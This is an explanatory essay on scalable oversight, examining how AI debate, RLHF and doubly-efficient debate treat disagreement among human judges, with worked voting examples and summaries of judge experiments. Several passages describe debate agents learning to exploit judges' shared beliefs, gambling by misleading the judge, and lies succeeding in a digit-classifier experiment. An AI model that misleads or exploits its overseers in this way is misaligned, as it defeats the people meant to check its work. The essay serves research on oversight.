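# One overseer or many: how AI oversight proposals treat disagreement among the humans who judge

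## The people behind the word "human" in oversight proposals

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into ways of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for anyone to check unaided. Proposals usually describe a single "human" who judges the AI's output and whose judgment is the standard for its behaviour. In practice, companies collect judgments from many people, and those people disagree.

Suppose a chain of clinics offers its patients an assistant that runs on a language model from an AI company. A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks it whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant gives the usual over-the-counter dose, says a few days' use is fine for most adults, and suggests that she check with a pharmacist, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with some tablets, strain the kidneys. The chain pays two physicians to judge whether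 this reply is acceptable. One passes it, and the other fails it because the assistant never asked which tablets she takes. The patient thinks the assistant avoided a simple question. The chain's policy team would prefer that the assistant not name doses at all.

Splits like the one between the physicians are common. In HealthBench, a large test collection, physicians mark whether an AI's reply to a health question meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Deleting the votes of seven outliers lowered that rate by 0.06 of a percentage point, so a few eccentric graders do not explain the disagreement. In 94% of the cases only two physicians had given a verdict, so a split there left no majority.

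### One human on paper

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. People most want help from AI where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident that the help is any good. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents this circularity as a potential "dependency trap".

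Oversight proposals cannot easily remove the human, because many tasks have no answer key. An AI agent that analyses a dataset makes dozens of choices, each with several plausible options, under requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then report the most surprising one. Somebody has to judge whether such work was reasonable, and two competent analysts may well disagree. Yet the same paper introduces debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over whether an output is correct, with the words "a human judges the outcome".

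That habit, the single-overseer assumption, treats all human judgment in a proposal or proof as if it came from one person with one consistent set of answers. An overseer here is whoever's judgment a scheme treats as the standard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that current protocols "assume that a single human can provide a clear and correct judgement" on each piece of a task, whereas on hard research questions human experts will probably disagree about some of the pieces. They trace the assumption to three 2018 papers, one each on debate, amplification (which builds an answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones) and recursive reward modeling (which trains a model to predict human approval and uses AI help in the judging). Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the four who wrote the 2026 paper, was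 also the lead author of the debate paper.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, is usually modeled as if all the feedback came from one person. Casper and colleagues write this model as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the output shown, H is the human, ε is random noise and y is the feedback. If two people respond differently to the same output, the difference has to be counted as noise, along with the effects of fatigue and misclicks. Casper and colleagues instead replace H with a distribution of humans and draw a particular person from it, in a particular context, for each piece of feedback, so two answers can differ because the people differ.

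Holding the judge fixed is a useful simplification because it lets a theorist ask whether a weak judge can supervise a much stronger system at all, which is already a hard question. Experimenters have mostly made the same simplification. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), existing debate experiments rely on one judge for each question. The new study adds groups of three to seven judges who either vote independently or deliberate.

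### Who does the judging

Raters, like the two physicians, are people a company pays or asks to compare or score AI outputs. They judge on behalf of someone they have never met, usually from the text alone. One psychiatrist who had scored mental-health replies said that each rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people.

Users are the people who receive the model's answer. Much oversight research concerns training, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that once a system is in service, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The woman with the sore knee is in that position. She knows which tablets she takes, which neither physician knew, but she probably knows less than they do about kidneys.

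The clinic chain is an operator, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. Its policy team also judges replies, considering liability and what the chain's own doctors would say.

Developers, the companies that train the models, are easy to overlook because they often act through the raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, who wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when hiring. A reader told only that the model had "human feedback" would be unlikely to guess that its raters were chosen partly for agreeing with the researchers. Developers also act directly, by ranking their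 own rules above users' wishes in deployed assistants.

That leaves the people whom the AI's behaviour affects but nobody asks. In the clinic, they might include the daughter who looks after the patient or the pharmacist who gets the follow-up question. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study of how psychiatrists score AI replies about mental health, makes the same point about patients, caregivers, peer supporters and community health workers. These people experience care differently from psychiatrists and may hold other views of what an AI should do. Jafari and colleagues expect that including them would increase disagreement, so wider consultation may not produce a cleaner signal.

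### Slips, mistakes and differences of value

The usual response to disagreement is to ask more people and average. Whether that works depends on why they disagree.

Sometimes a rater slips, judging the same evidence differently because of haste or tiredness. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. On cases of atypia, the borderline category, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. More raters help because slips are independent and don't lean in any particular direction. If each of three raters gives the right verdict 90% of the time, a majority of them does so about 97% of the time. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that slips could make up 20 to 40% of the variation that their other factors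 left unexplained, but say they lack the data to measure this share.

In a factual disagreement, somebody is mistaken. Two physicians may differ over whether an ibuprofen dose is safe with a given blood-pressure tablet, but the answer depends on pharmacology, whether or not either of them knows it. Coyne uses medication dosage as his example of a question where raters' judgments are evidence about something independent of the raters. The classical argument for asking more raters is Condorcet's jury theorem. If every rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

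Extra raters help with facts when most people are more often right than wrong and their errors are independent. Coyne notes doubts about how widely the theorem applies, and both conditions can fail. Casper and colleagues observe that mistakes correlate across raters. For example, they say people choosing text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to favour evasive answers with little content. Bowkis and colleagues warn of systematic biases that human reviewers share, and note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, without supporting evidence. Polling more physicists would have given the same answer with more confidence.

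Better information may reduce factual disagreement more than additional judges would. HealthBench physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, against 13.2% where it had no such gap. Where the medicine was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as the baseline. The effect is real but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, it is consistent with the clinic example, where the two physicians may agree once both know which tablets the woman takes.

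Two people can share all the facts and still want different things from the AI because their values differ. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. One scale covered boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply marked the limits of what an AI can offer. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2. One reason, found in interviews, was that the strictest reserved high marks for replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not from a professional. The most lenient was content if a reply made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

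Hiring a hundred more psychiatrists would give a more precise estimate of the average rating, but it would not show which psychiatrists are right, and the average depends on who is hired. If lenient psychiatrists give a 4 and strict ones give a 2, an evenly split panel averages 3, while a panel with three lenient members for every strict one averages 3.5. Further discussion might produce agreement, but Jafari and colleagues doubt its value because one side would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

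Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, scored each reply only once, and Jafari and colleagues themselves call the result an existence proof that needs replication. Part of the disagreement may also come from missing facts. If a trial showed that constant reminders drive suicidal users away from help, some strict scorers might relent. But such evidence narrows the disagreement only as far as people agree on what to do with it, and no trial can settle how much risk to accept for how much openness. Coyne thinks that treating raters as evidence on such questions is the wrong model, and that either the developers should decide and take responsibility for the decision, or a representative group should get real authority to decide. There can be good reasons of fairness to ask many people in the second case, but they are reasons for holding a vote, and the result has the standing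 of a vote.

### Three questions for any proposal

An oversight proposal can be clear about its AI and vague about its people. Three questions bring out what it implies about them:

1. Does it contain an aggregation rule, an explicit procedure for turning several people's differing judgments into one decision?
2. If it has no such rule, whose judgment prevails?
3. Does its guarantee survive pooling, that is, treating the answers of several people as if they came from one source?

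A majority vote is the obvious way to combine judgments, but it needs rules for who votes and what happens in a tie. Most of HealthBench has two graders per case, so when they disagree, there is no majority.

When there is no rule for handling disagreement, someone still decides how to handle it, whether by writing the scoring guide, dropping raters who disagree too often, or choosing a training method in which the majority view wins. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging scores is itself a policy choice, since it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the clinical risk. Handing the scoring to a machine does not avoid this choice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, replicated a finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agree with one another. Such a grader is consistent and cheap to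 run, but it still has to favor one side when physicians disagree.

A guarantee is a proved or argued claim that a scheme yields correct or aligned behaviour if its stated assumptions hold. Formal work on debate models the human as a judge function, H, which takes a statement and returns a verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the proofs in this work as treating those verdicts as the definition of what is correct. The paper instead models the human as a checker who may make mistakes, and its guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Such rates can account for slips and some factual mistakes, but they have no obvious place for a disagreement over values, where nobody has carried out the check wrongly.

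Some writers avoid the problem by limiting their claims. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) covers a single principal, the one person on whose behalf the AI acts. According to the paper, its control arrangements would accommodate several principals, but its analysis of who is responsible for what would need further work to cover them.

### Two ways to survive pooling

"The guarantee still holds with many judges" can mean two things, and they come apart quickly.

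It may hold for the pooled judgment as a new object. Put "the majority verdict of this panel" wherever the proof has H, and check that the proof still goes through. If it does, the AI ends up behaving as the panel's majority would approve. This takes more than it seems to. The panel must return one settled verdict for each statement, which it will not do if different people happen to be on duty each time. If the proof needs verdicts on connected statements to fit together, a majority may fail even when every member is perfectly consistent. Let three physicians agree that the ibuprofen reply is acceptable only if the dose is right and the warning is sufficient:

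| | Dose right? | Warning sufficient? | Reply acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Physician 2 | yes | no | no |
| Physician 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row except the last is consistent. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. It matters for oversight because many schemes break a hard question into easier parts. Such a scheme would approve the reply if it polled these physicians on the parts, but reject it if it polled them on the whole question.

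The guarantee may instead hold for each person in the pool, so that the AI behaves as it would have if that person had been the only overseer. This claim is much stronger. Slips do not undermine it, since people would generally disown their own slips. Factual mistakes need not undermine it either, if everyone would accept the true answer on seeing the evidence. But it fails when the same output has to satisfy two overseers with different values, since one reply cannot both include a dose to satisfy the patient and omit it to satisfy the policy team.

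A scheme can pass the pooled test while failing this one for a few people or for everybody. A majority vote gives at least the majority its own verdict, but averaging may give nobody theirs. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average is a 3, which neither gave, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that such averages reflect no expert's actual clinical judgment. The individual guarantee can sometimes be restored if the system answers different people differently, for example by including doses in its answers to one clinic's patients but not another's. But someone then has to decide whose standard governs which conversation, and in the ibuprofen case the patient and the policy team are both party to the same conversation.

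## AI safety via debate: one judge, with a majority vote as a fallback

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, began with the ways people can train an AI. On easy tasks, such as labelling images, a person can show it what to do. On harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot demonstrate the task but can recognise success. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. They proposed training a second AI to point out such flaws and letting the first one reply.

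### How the game works

The simplest version has two AI agents and one human judge:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

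The judge works from instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, an agent can answer questions directly, without a debate on each one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The agents follow one line of argument down to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places. The judge takes the result as evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals can see who won without being able to assess the moves.

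Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, an agent that plays optimally will be honest, because an opponent would expose a lie and win. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

The example debate about where to go on vacation in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) has only one traveller, who is also the judge. One agent objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, which settles the objection for that judge. If a couple were travelling together and one of them hated heat, the reply would be true of only one of them, and no further argument about the facts would help. Irving and Askell write mainly about the values of one individual "because the problem is already hard for a single person", but they add that the group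 case matters too.

### A theorem with a hand-picked judge

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human with a judge function H that returns either true or false. H must run in polynomial time, which means its running time may grow like the square or cube of the statement's length, for example, but may not double with every added letter. H therefore represents a judge with limited time, while the debaters have unlimited computing power.

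On its own, H can answer only the questions it can work out for itself, a class that computer scientists call P. If one agent proposes a solution and H only checks it, H can answer questions in the larger class NP. Completing a large sudoku is hard, for example, but checking a finished one is easy. Adding an opponent extends this to questions of the form "does Alice have a move such that, whatever Bob replies, H returns true?" If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

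Counting primes shows how debate lets a weak judge settle a large count. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and the two numbers must add up to seven. The true numbers are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she claims three for the upper half, Bob points there, and she has to split that half in two and lie about one of the pieces. After two more splits she is claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime. H checks that number and Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a hundred rounds can settle a count that nobody could do by hand.

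The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE "we can choose a polynomial time judge" so that optimal play solves the problem in a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question. The judge is chosen after the problem, to suit it. For the primes, the judge is a procedure that can add and can test one number. The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular person or group is a suitable judge for a question about ibuprofen. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies only and note that the theory models judges as "limited but free of error".

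One can also start with a fixed judge and ask which problem debate solves. Any polynomial-time judge, wise or foolish, defines the problem of deciding which questions Alice can win in front of it, and optimal play solves that problem correctly.

The majority vote of a fixed panel also counts as a judge in the theorem's sense. A single function can run three judge functions and return the verdict that at least two of them give. This takes about three times as long as running one judge, which is still polynomial time. Optimal play therefore produces the answer that the panel's majority supports. The guarantee still holds with a panel, but only in the weaker of the two ways described earlier, because the panel's verdict becomes the new standard.

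When a majority vote decides the debate, optimal play can produce an answer that every member of the panel considers false. Suppose the question is whether any acceptable reply to the woman with the sore knee exists, and the debate is as short as possible, so that Alice proposes one reply and three physicians vote on it. One physician accepts only a reply that asks about her tablets before anything else, another only a reply that gives the usual dose with a warning, and the third only a reply that sends her to a pharmacist and names no dose. If any one of them judged alone, Alice would win by offering the reply that physician accepts, so all three believe that an acceptable reply exists. But when they vote as a panel, even her best reply loses by two votes to one, and the debate returns "no".

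The 2018 proof also does not cover a panel whose members change from one debate to the next, but later work on debate with random human answers covers this case.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a more detailed model, in which the judge is a setting of the game and not a player. The choice of judge determines which arguments the agents may make, when the debate ends and how much each side earns. The function that measures how far an answer is from the truth belongs to the environment, which is the same for every judge. Two judges can therefore differ in how well they find the truth, but the truth is the same for both. That is reasonable for the primes. It is harder to accept for another of their examples, the question of which restaurant to visit, because there the distance from the truth could be how dissatisfied one would be with each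 restaurant, which depends on who is eating.

### Where the majority vote comes in

"AI safety via debate" (2018) suggests using several judges as a remedy for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects. Kovařík and Carey allow for a debate so biased that no number of honest arguments will convince the judge.

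Irving and colleagues think debate works for judges above some threshold of ability, and they list five things to try if people fall below it. Two involve differences between judges. A majority of several randomly chosen judges "may be better than one", and if some people judge better than others, the better judges' votes could get more weight. The other three are better instructions, training for judges, and identifying the questions on which people's judgments are too poor to trust.

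The original proposal gives no further detail on how to combine judgments. Irving and colleagues do not specify how many judges should vote, what happens in a tie, whether the judges may talk to each other, or whether the panel votes once on the winner or separately on each disputed statement. No theorem covers the panel or the weights. Without a panel, the outcome depends on the judgment of one person, whom the developer hires and instructs.

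*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* examines how judges differ in more detail. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that would help a strong judge overcome biases but make a weak judge's biases worse, so the choice of judges matters a good deal. They hope to find, train or assemble "superjudges", following the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Developers could identify good judges by comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time to think, or of experts. Irving and Askell would prefer ways of filtering judges that need no independent source of truth, since debate is meant for questions that have none, and they warn that a filter may introduce its own biases. They think training an advanced AI at full scale could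 take thousands or tens of thousands of people, with the better judges getting more weight or a supervisory role.

They also separate disagreement from error, which the 2018 paper does not do. They expect that even people with all the facts and unlimited time to reflect would still disagree about which actions are good. When the answer to a question depends on such a disagreement, they want the AI to choose an action that is reasonable either way, or to hand the question back for more human deliberation. If neither is possible, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback.

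A majority vote makes this advice harder to follow, because a 55 to 45 split and a unanimous vote produce the same verdict. An AI trained only on verdicts would not learn which questions divide the judges. Inaction is also less neutral in the clinic than it sounds, because an assistant that declines to name a dose does what the policy team wanted and what the patient complained about.

### What a vote adds when judges err separately, and when they err together

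Condorcet's jury theorem is based on a formula for the chance that a majority of judges is right. If an odd number n of independent judges are each right with probability p, that chance is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) over every k from (n+1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. That is the probability that exactly two are right, 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, plus the probability that all three are right, 0.7³ = 0.343. A majority of eleven such judges is right about 92% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do worse. Irving and Askell mention that a majority vote can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the judges are right more or less than half the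 time.

Belief bias undermines the assumption of independence, because people who share a belief tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions, but on the remaining quarter a common belief points the wrong way and each judge is right only 40% of the time. The average judge is still right 70% of the time, as before. The vote now does much less:

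| Number of judges | Right 70% of the time on every question | Right 80% of the time on most questions, 40% on a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 75.5% |

With the shared belief, a panel of 101 does worse than a panel of eleven. The large panel is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the others, so adding more judges lowers its accuracy to 75%. Someone who measured only average accuracy would see 70% in both cases and might reasonably expect the results in the first column.

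In debate, that troublesome quarter will probably grow, because the agents train against the judges, and an agent that would lose an honest exchange has an incentive to steer it towards premises on which the judges go wrong. The one experiment in the 2018 paper hints at this. A small image classifier, acting as judge, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. When two agents chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong one, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9.

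Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let the agents reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest agent could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. More classifiers judging under the same rule would probably have the same blind spot, and a vote among them would not remove it.

Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts about theoretical computer science, in which one layperson had a small part and several others read the finished transcript. Even the layperson who took part mistook the liar for the honest expert, because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, about quantum computers, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest expert. These were two informal trials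 with different questions, so they prove little. Still, a vote can't fix a misunderstanding that all the voters share, while a single question to the expert might.

In theory, giving more accurate judges more weight can beat a simple majority vote. If one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and all three err independently, a simple majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. Giving the best judge the deciding vote brings accuracy back to 90%, but it is hard to know who the best judge is. One method that Irving and colleagues suggest is to compare each judge with the majority vote. Where the majority shares a false belief, this method takes weight away from the judges who don't share it.

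### How the voting rule changes what the agents learn

The discussion so far assumes that the arguments stay the same when the number of judges changes. But in training, the agents adapt to whatever wins, so the voting rule also affects which arguments the judges see.

Suppose an agent can make one of two arguments. Argument X appeals to a belief that 55% of people hold. It always persuades them and never persuades anyone else. Argument Y does not depend on that belief. It either works on everyone or on no one, and it works 80% of the time. The agent will learn whichever argument wins more often, and that depends on how many judges vote:

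| Judges drawn at random | X wins | Y wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 57% | 80% |
| 11 | 63% | 80% |
| 101 | 84% | 80% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

A single randomly chosen judge rewards Y, because an agent that relies on X loses whenever the judge comes from the other 45%. A large panel that decides by majority vote rewards X, because the 55% will nearly always outnumber the rest and the agent gains almost nothing by persuading anyone else. In this example, the advantage shifts from Y to X at about seventy judges.

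A developer is unlikely to seat seventy people for every debate, but a trained model can have the same effect as a large panel. Irving and colleagues expect people to have too little time to judge every debate, so they propose training a model on human verdicts to judge most of them. If that model learns from many people and returns whichever verdict is more likely, X will win every time, just as it would with an enormous panel. If the agent instead earns the predicted share of people who would side with it, X earns 0.55 and Y earns 0.8 on average, so Y is again the better choice. The same human verdicts could lead to either result, depending on how an engineer turns them into a reward.

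Irving and colleagues do consider replacing a plain win or loss with a graded score, though for another reason. An agent that is losing under a win-or-lose rule has an incentive to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge, and a graded score could remove that incentive. Each agent's share of the vote would be one such score, and it would also keep the minority's opinion relevant to the agent.

Weighting judges can have the opposite effect. If a developer keeps the judges who agree most often with the majority, the 45% who are unmoved by X gradually leave the pool. Once they are gone, X wins every time, even with a single judge.

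X might still be true, since the belief behind it might be correct and the 45% might be wrong. The large panel is also not a mistake if the aim is for the majority to rule. But "AI safety via debate" offers the majority vote as a cure for belief bias, and under a large panel the agents have the most to gain from appealing to a belief that most people hold, whether or not it is true.

### Experiments with judges who differ

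For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about short stories. The judges had not read the stories. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a "consultancy", in which one expert argues for an answer that is right half the time.

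The judges differed considerably in accuracy. The better half were right at least 90% of the time, and the top two got all 36 of their debates right. This is only weak evidence for weighting judges, because the numbers are small. If those two judged 18 debates each, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would have a 15% chance of a perfect record. Because the stories were fiction, almost every judge began with no opinion about the answer. Michael and colleagues list strong prior views, and political or ethical questions, among the things they did not test.

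Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters and similar reading questions. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% with no help. Before the main experiment, the researchers cut their pool from 30 judges to 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They chose these criteria to avoid selecting people using the right answers. This filter is sensible for questions with one clear answer, but on a contested question it would remove people for holding the minority view.

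*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) brought in judges with strong prior views about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that fact-checkers had compared with journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones.

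Each judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then went through three rounds with the AI, and then gave a final verdict. In the debates, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts, and in the consultancies one copy argued for a verdict that was right half the time. The judges could put questions to the models but could not read the sources themselves. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

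| | Mainstream judges, before → after | Sceptical judges, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, was larger for mainstream judges: 15.2 percentage points in final accuracy, against 4.7 for sceptics. But debate raised both groups' accuracy by almost the same amount, about seven points. The advantages differ because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. When the adviser argued for a falsehood, mainstream judges who had started out right still had the right answer at the end only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges also switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared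 with 8.6% of debates.

The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues give its p-value as 0.2 in their text but as below 0.01 in a figure caption, and with about 220 sessions of each kind, the larger value is the plausible one. They also conclude that debate may equalise performance between mainstream and sceptical judges. They estimate that mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times the sceptics', which fits that conclusion, but the confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.71 allows for a sizeable gap in either direction.

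Another weakness of the comparison between debate and consultancy is that the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies, and Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before the AI spoke, judges were only slightly more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies, 63.2% against 61.4%, but the debate judges may still have been better at weighing arguments.

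For a panel, the most useful result may be that opposing beliefs made little difference to average accuracy. Even before the debates, the two groups were only about two points apart. The first jury calculation above also used judges who are right 70% of the time, and it gave 78.4% for a panel of three. But Rahman and colleagues had each judge decide alone and did not pool any votes, so the study doesn't show whether a panel would do that well. The averages also don't show whether mainstream judges and sceptics went wrong on the same claims. If they went wrong on different ones, a mixed panel would beat a panel drawn from either group; otherwise, mixing would add little.

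A model could simulate the missing panel members, and Rahman and colleagues tried something similar. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the debates. These imitations were more accurate than the people, at 78.5% against 70.1% when the debaters knew the judge's profile, but they were poor at predicting individual judges' verdicts. After a debate, an imitation gave the same verdict as the person it imitated 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o with no profile. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% who erred independently would agree about 61% of the time, so the profile did little to help the model predict how that person would decide. A panel of such imitations might do well on factual claims, but its votes would often differ from those of the people it imitates.

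The group experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* come closer to the panel that Irving and colleagues had in mind. But the groups have at most seven judges, which is too few to show how the voting rule affects the agents, at least in the example above. There, a panel of seven would still reward argument Y, which would have an 80% chance of winning, compared with 61% for X.

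## Debate with a human oracle: correctness as the share of raters who agree

The 2018 theorem requires a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same question. Raters who work in shifts don't, because today's physician may reject a reply that yesterday's physician accepted. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves results for a version of debate that allows for this variation.

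Doubly-efficient debate was mainly a response to the 2018 debaters' unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. In it, an honest debater needs only somewhat more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with no limit, and the judging side needs far less.

The formal model divides the judge's work between a verifier and an oracle. The verifier is a simple mechanical procedure that runs the debate and announces the winner. The oracle represents human judgment, and is a black box that answers yes-or-no questions without showing how it reached the answer. The task is a plan, called M, that a person could in principle carry out step by step, consulting the oracle wherever a step calls for judgment. Checking a long legal contract, for example, might mean consulting the oracle about every clause.

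If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the debate is short. Agent A carries out the plan and writes down the result of every step. Agent B names one step that it says A got wrong. The verifier checks only that step, consulting the oracle if the step requires a human judgment, and declares a winner. If A was honest, B has no wrong step to name, but if A cheated, B can find one by carrying out the plan itself. The verifier therefore needs at most one human answer, whether the plan covers a contract of ten clauses or ten thousand.

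This would break if two people took turns as the oracle. A might truthfully record that one lawyer accepts a clause, then lose because the other lawyer, who rejects it, is the oracle when B challenges the record.

### When the answers vary

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that answers at random, to capture "the fuzzy nature of human judgement". Each question has a fixed probability of getting a "yes", and each answer is drawn independently. For a single question, the same mathematics describes one person who wavers and a pool of people who hold firm but different views.

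A now claims that the plan would end in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and B disputes it. They go through the plan one step at a time:

1. A states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the results so far.
2. The agents draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each side supplies a number without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. Neither can steer the result if the other chooses at random.
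3. If the random number is no greater than A's stated probability, the step counts as a "yes". Otherwise it counts as a "no".
4. B may stop the debate. The verifier then puts this one step to the oracle many times and works out the share of "yes" answers. A wins if the share is close enough to the probability it stated, and B wins if it is not.
5. If B never stops the debate, A wins if the last step comes out "yes".

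An honest A wins at least 60% of the time when the right answer is "yes", and a dishonest A wins at most 40% of the time when it is "no". Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Debater A leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human would see a clear flaw in it. Debater B stops the debate, and the study goes to human raters. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, A wins.

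At this step, A has to predict what share of the raters will say the study is flawed. If 95% of them said so, A would lose, even though nearly all of them agreed with leaving the study out. Whether the study really is flawed makes no difference. In Condorcet's jury theorem, the share of votes is evidence about a separate fact, but here A has to report the share itself.

The quarter of raters who see no flaw still have some influence. When the stated probability of a flaw is 3/4, the step comes out "no flaw" in one run out of four, and in those runs the study stays in the review. In effect, one rater drawn at random makes each judgment, a method voting theorists call random ballot. The proof therefore contains a rule for handling disagreement, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues present it as a model of imprecise judgment and never recommend it for settling disputes.

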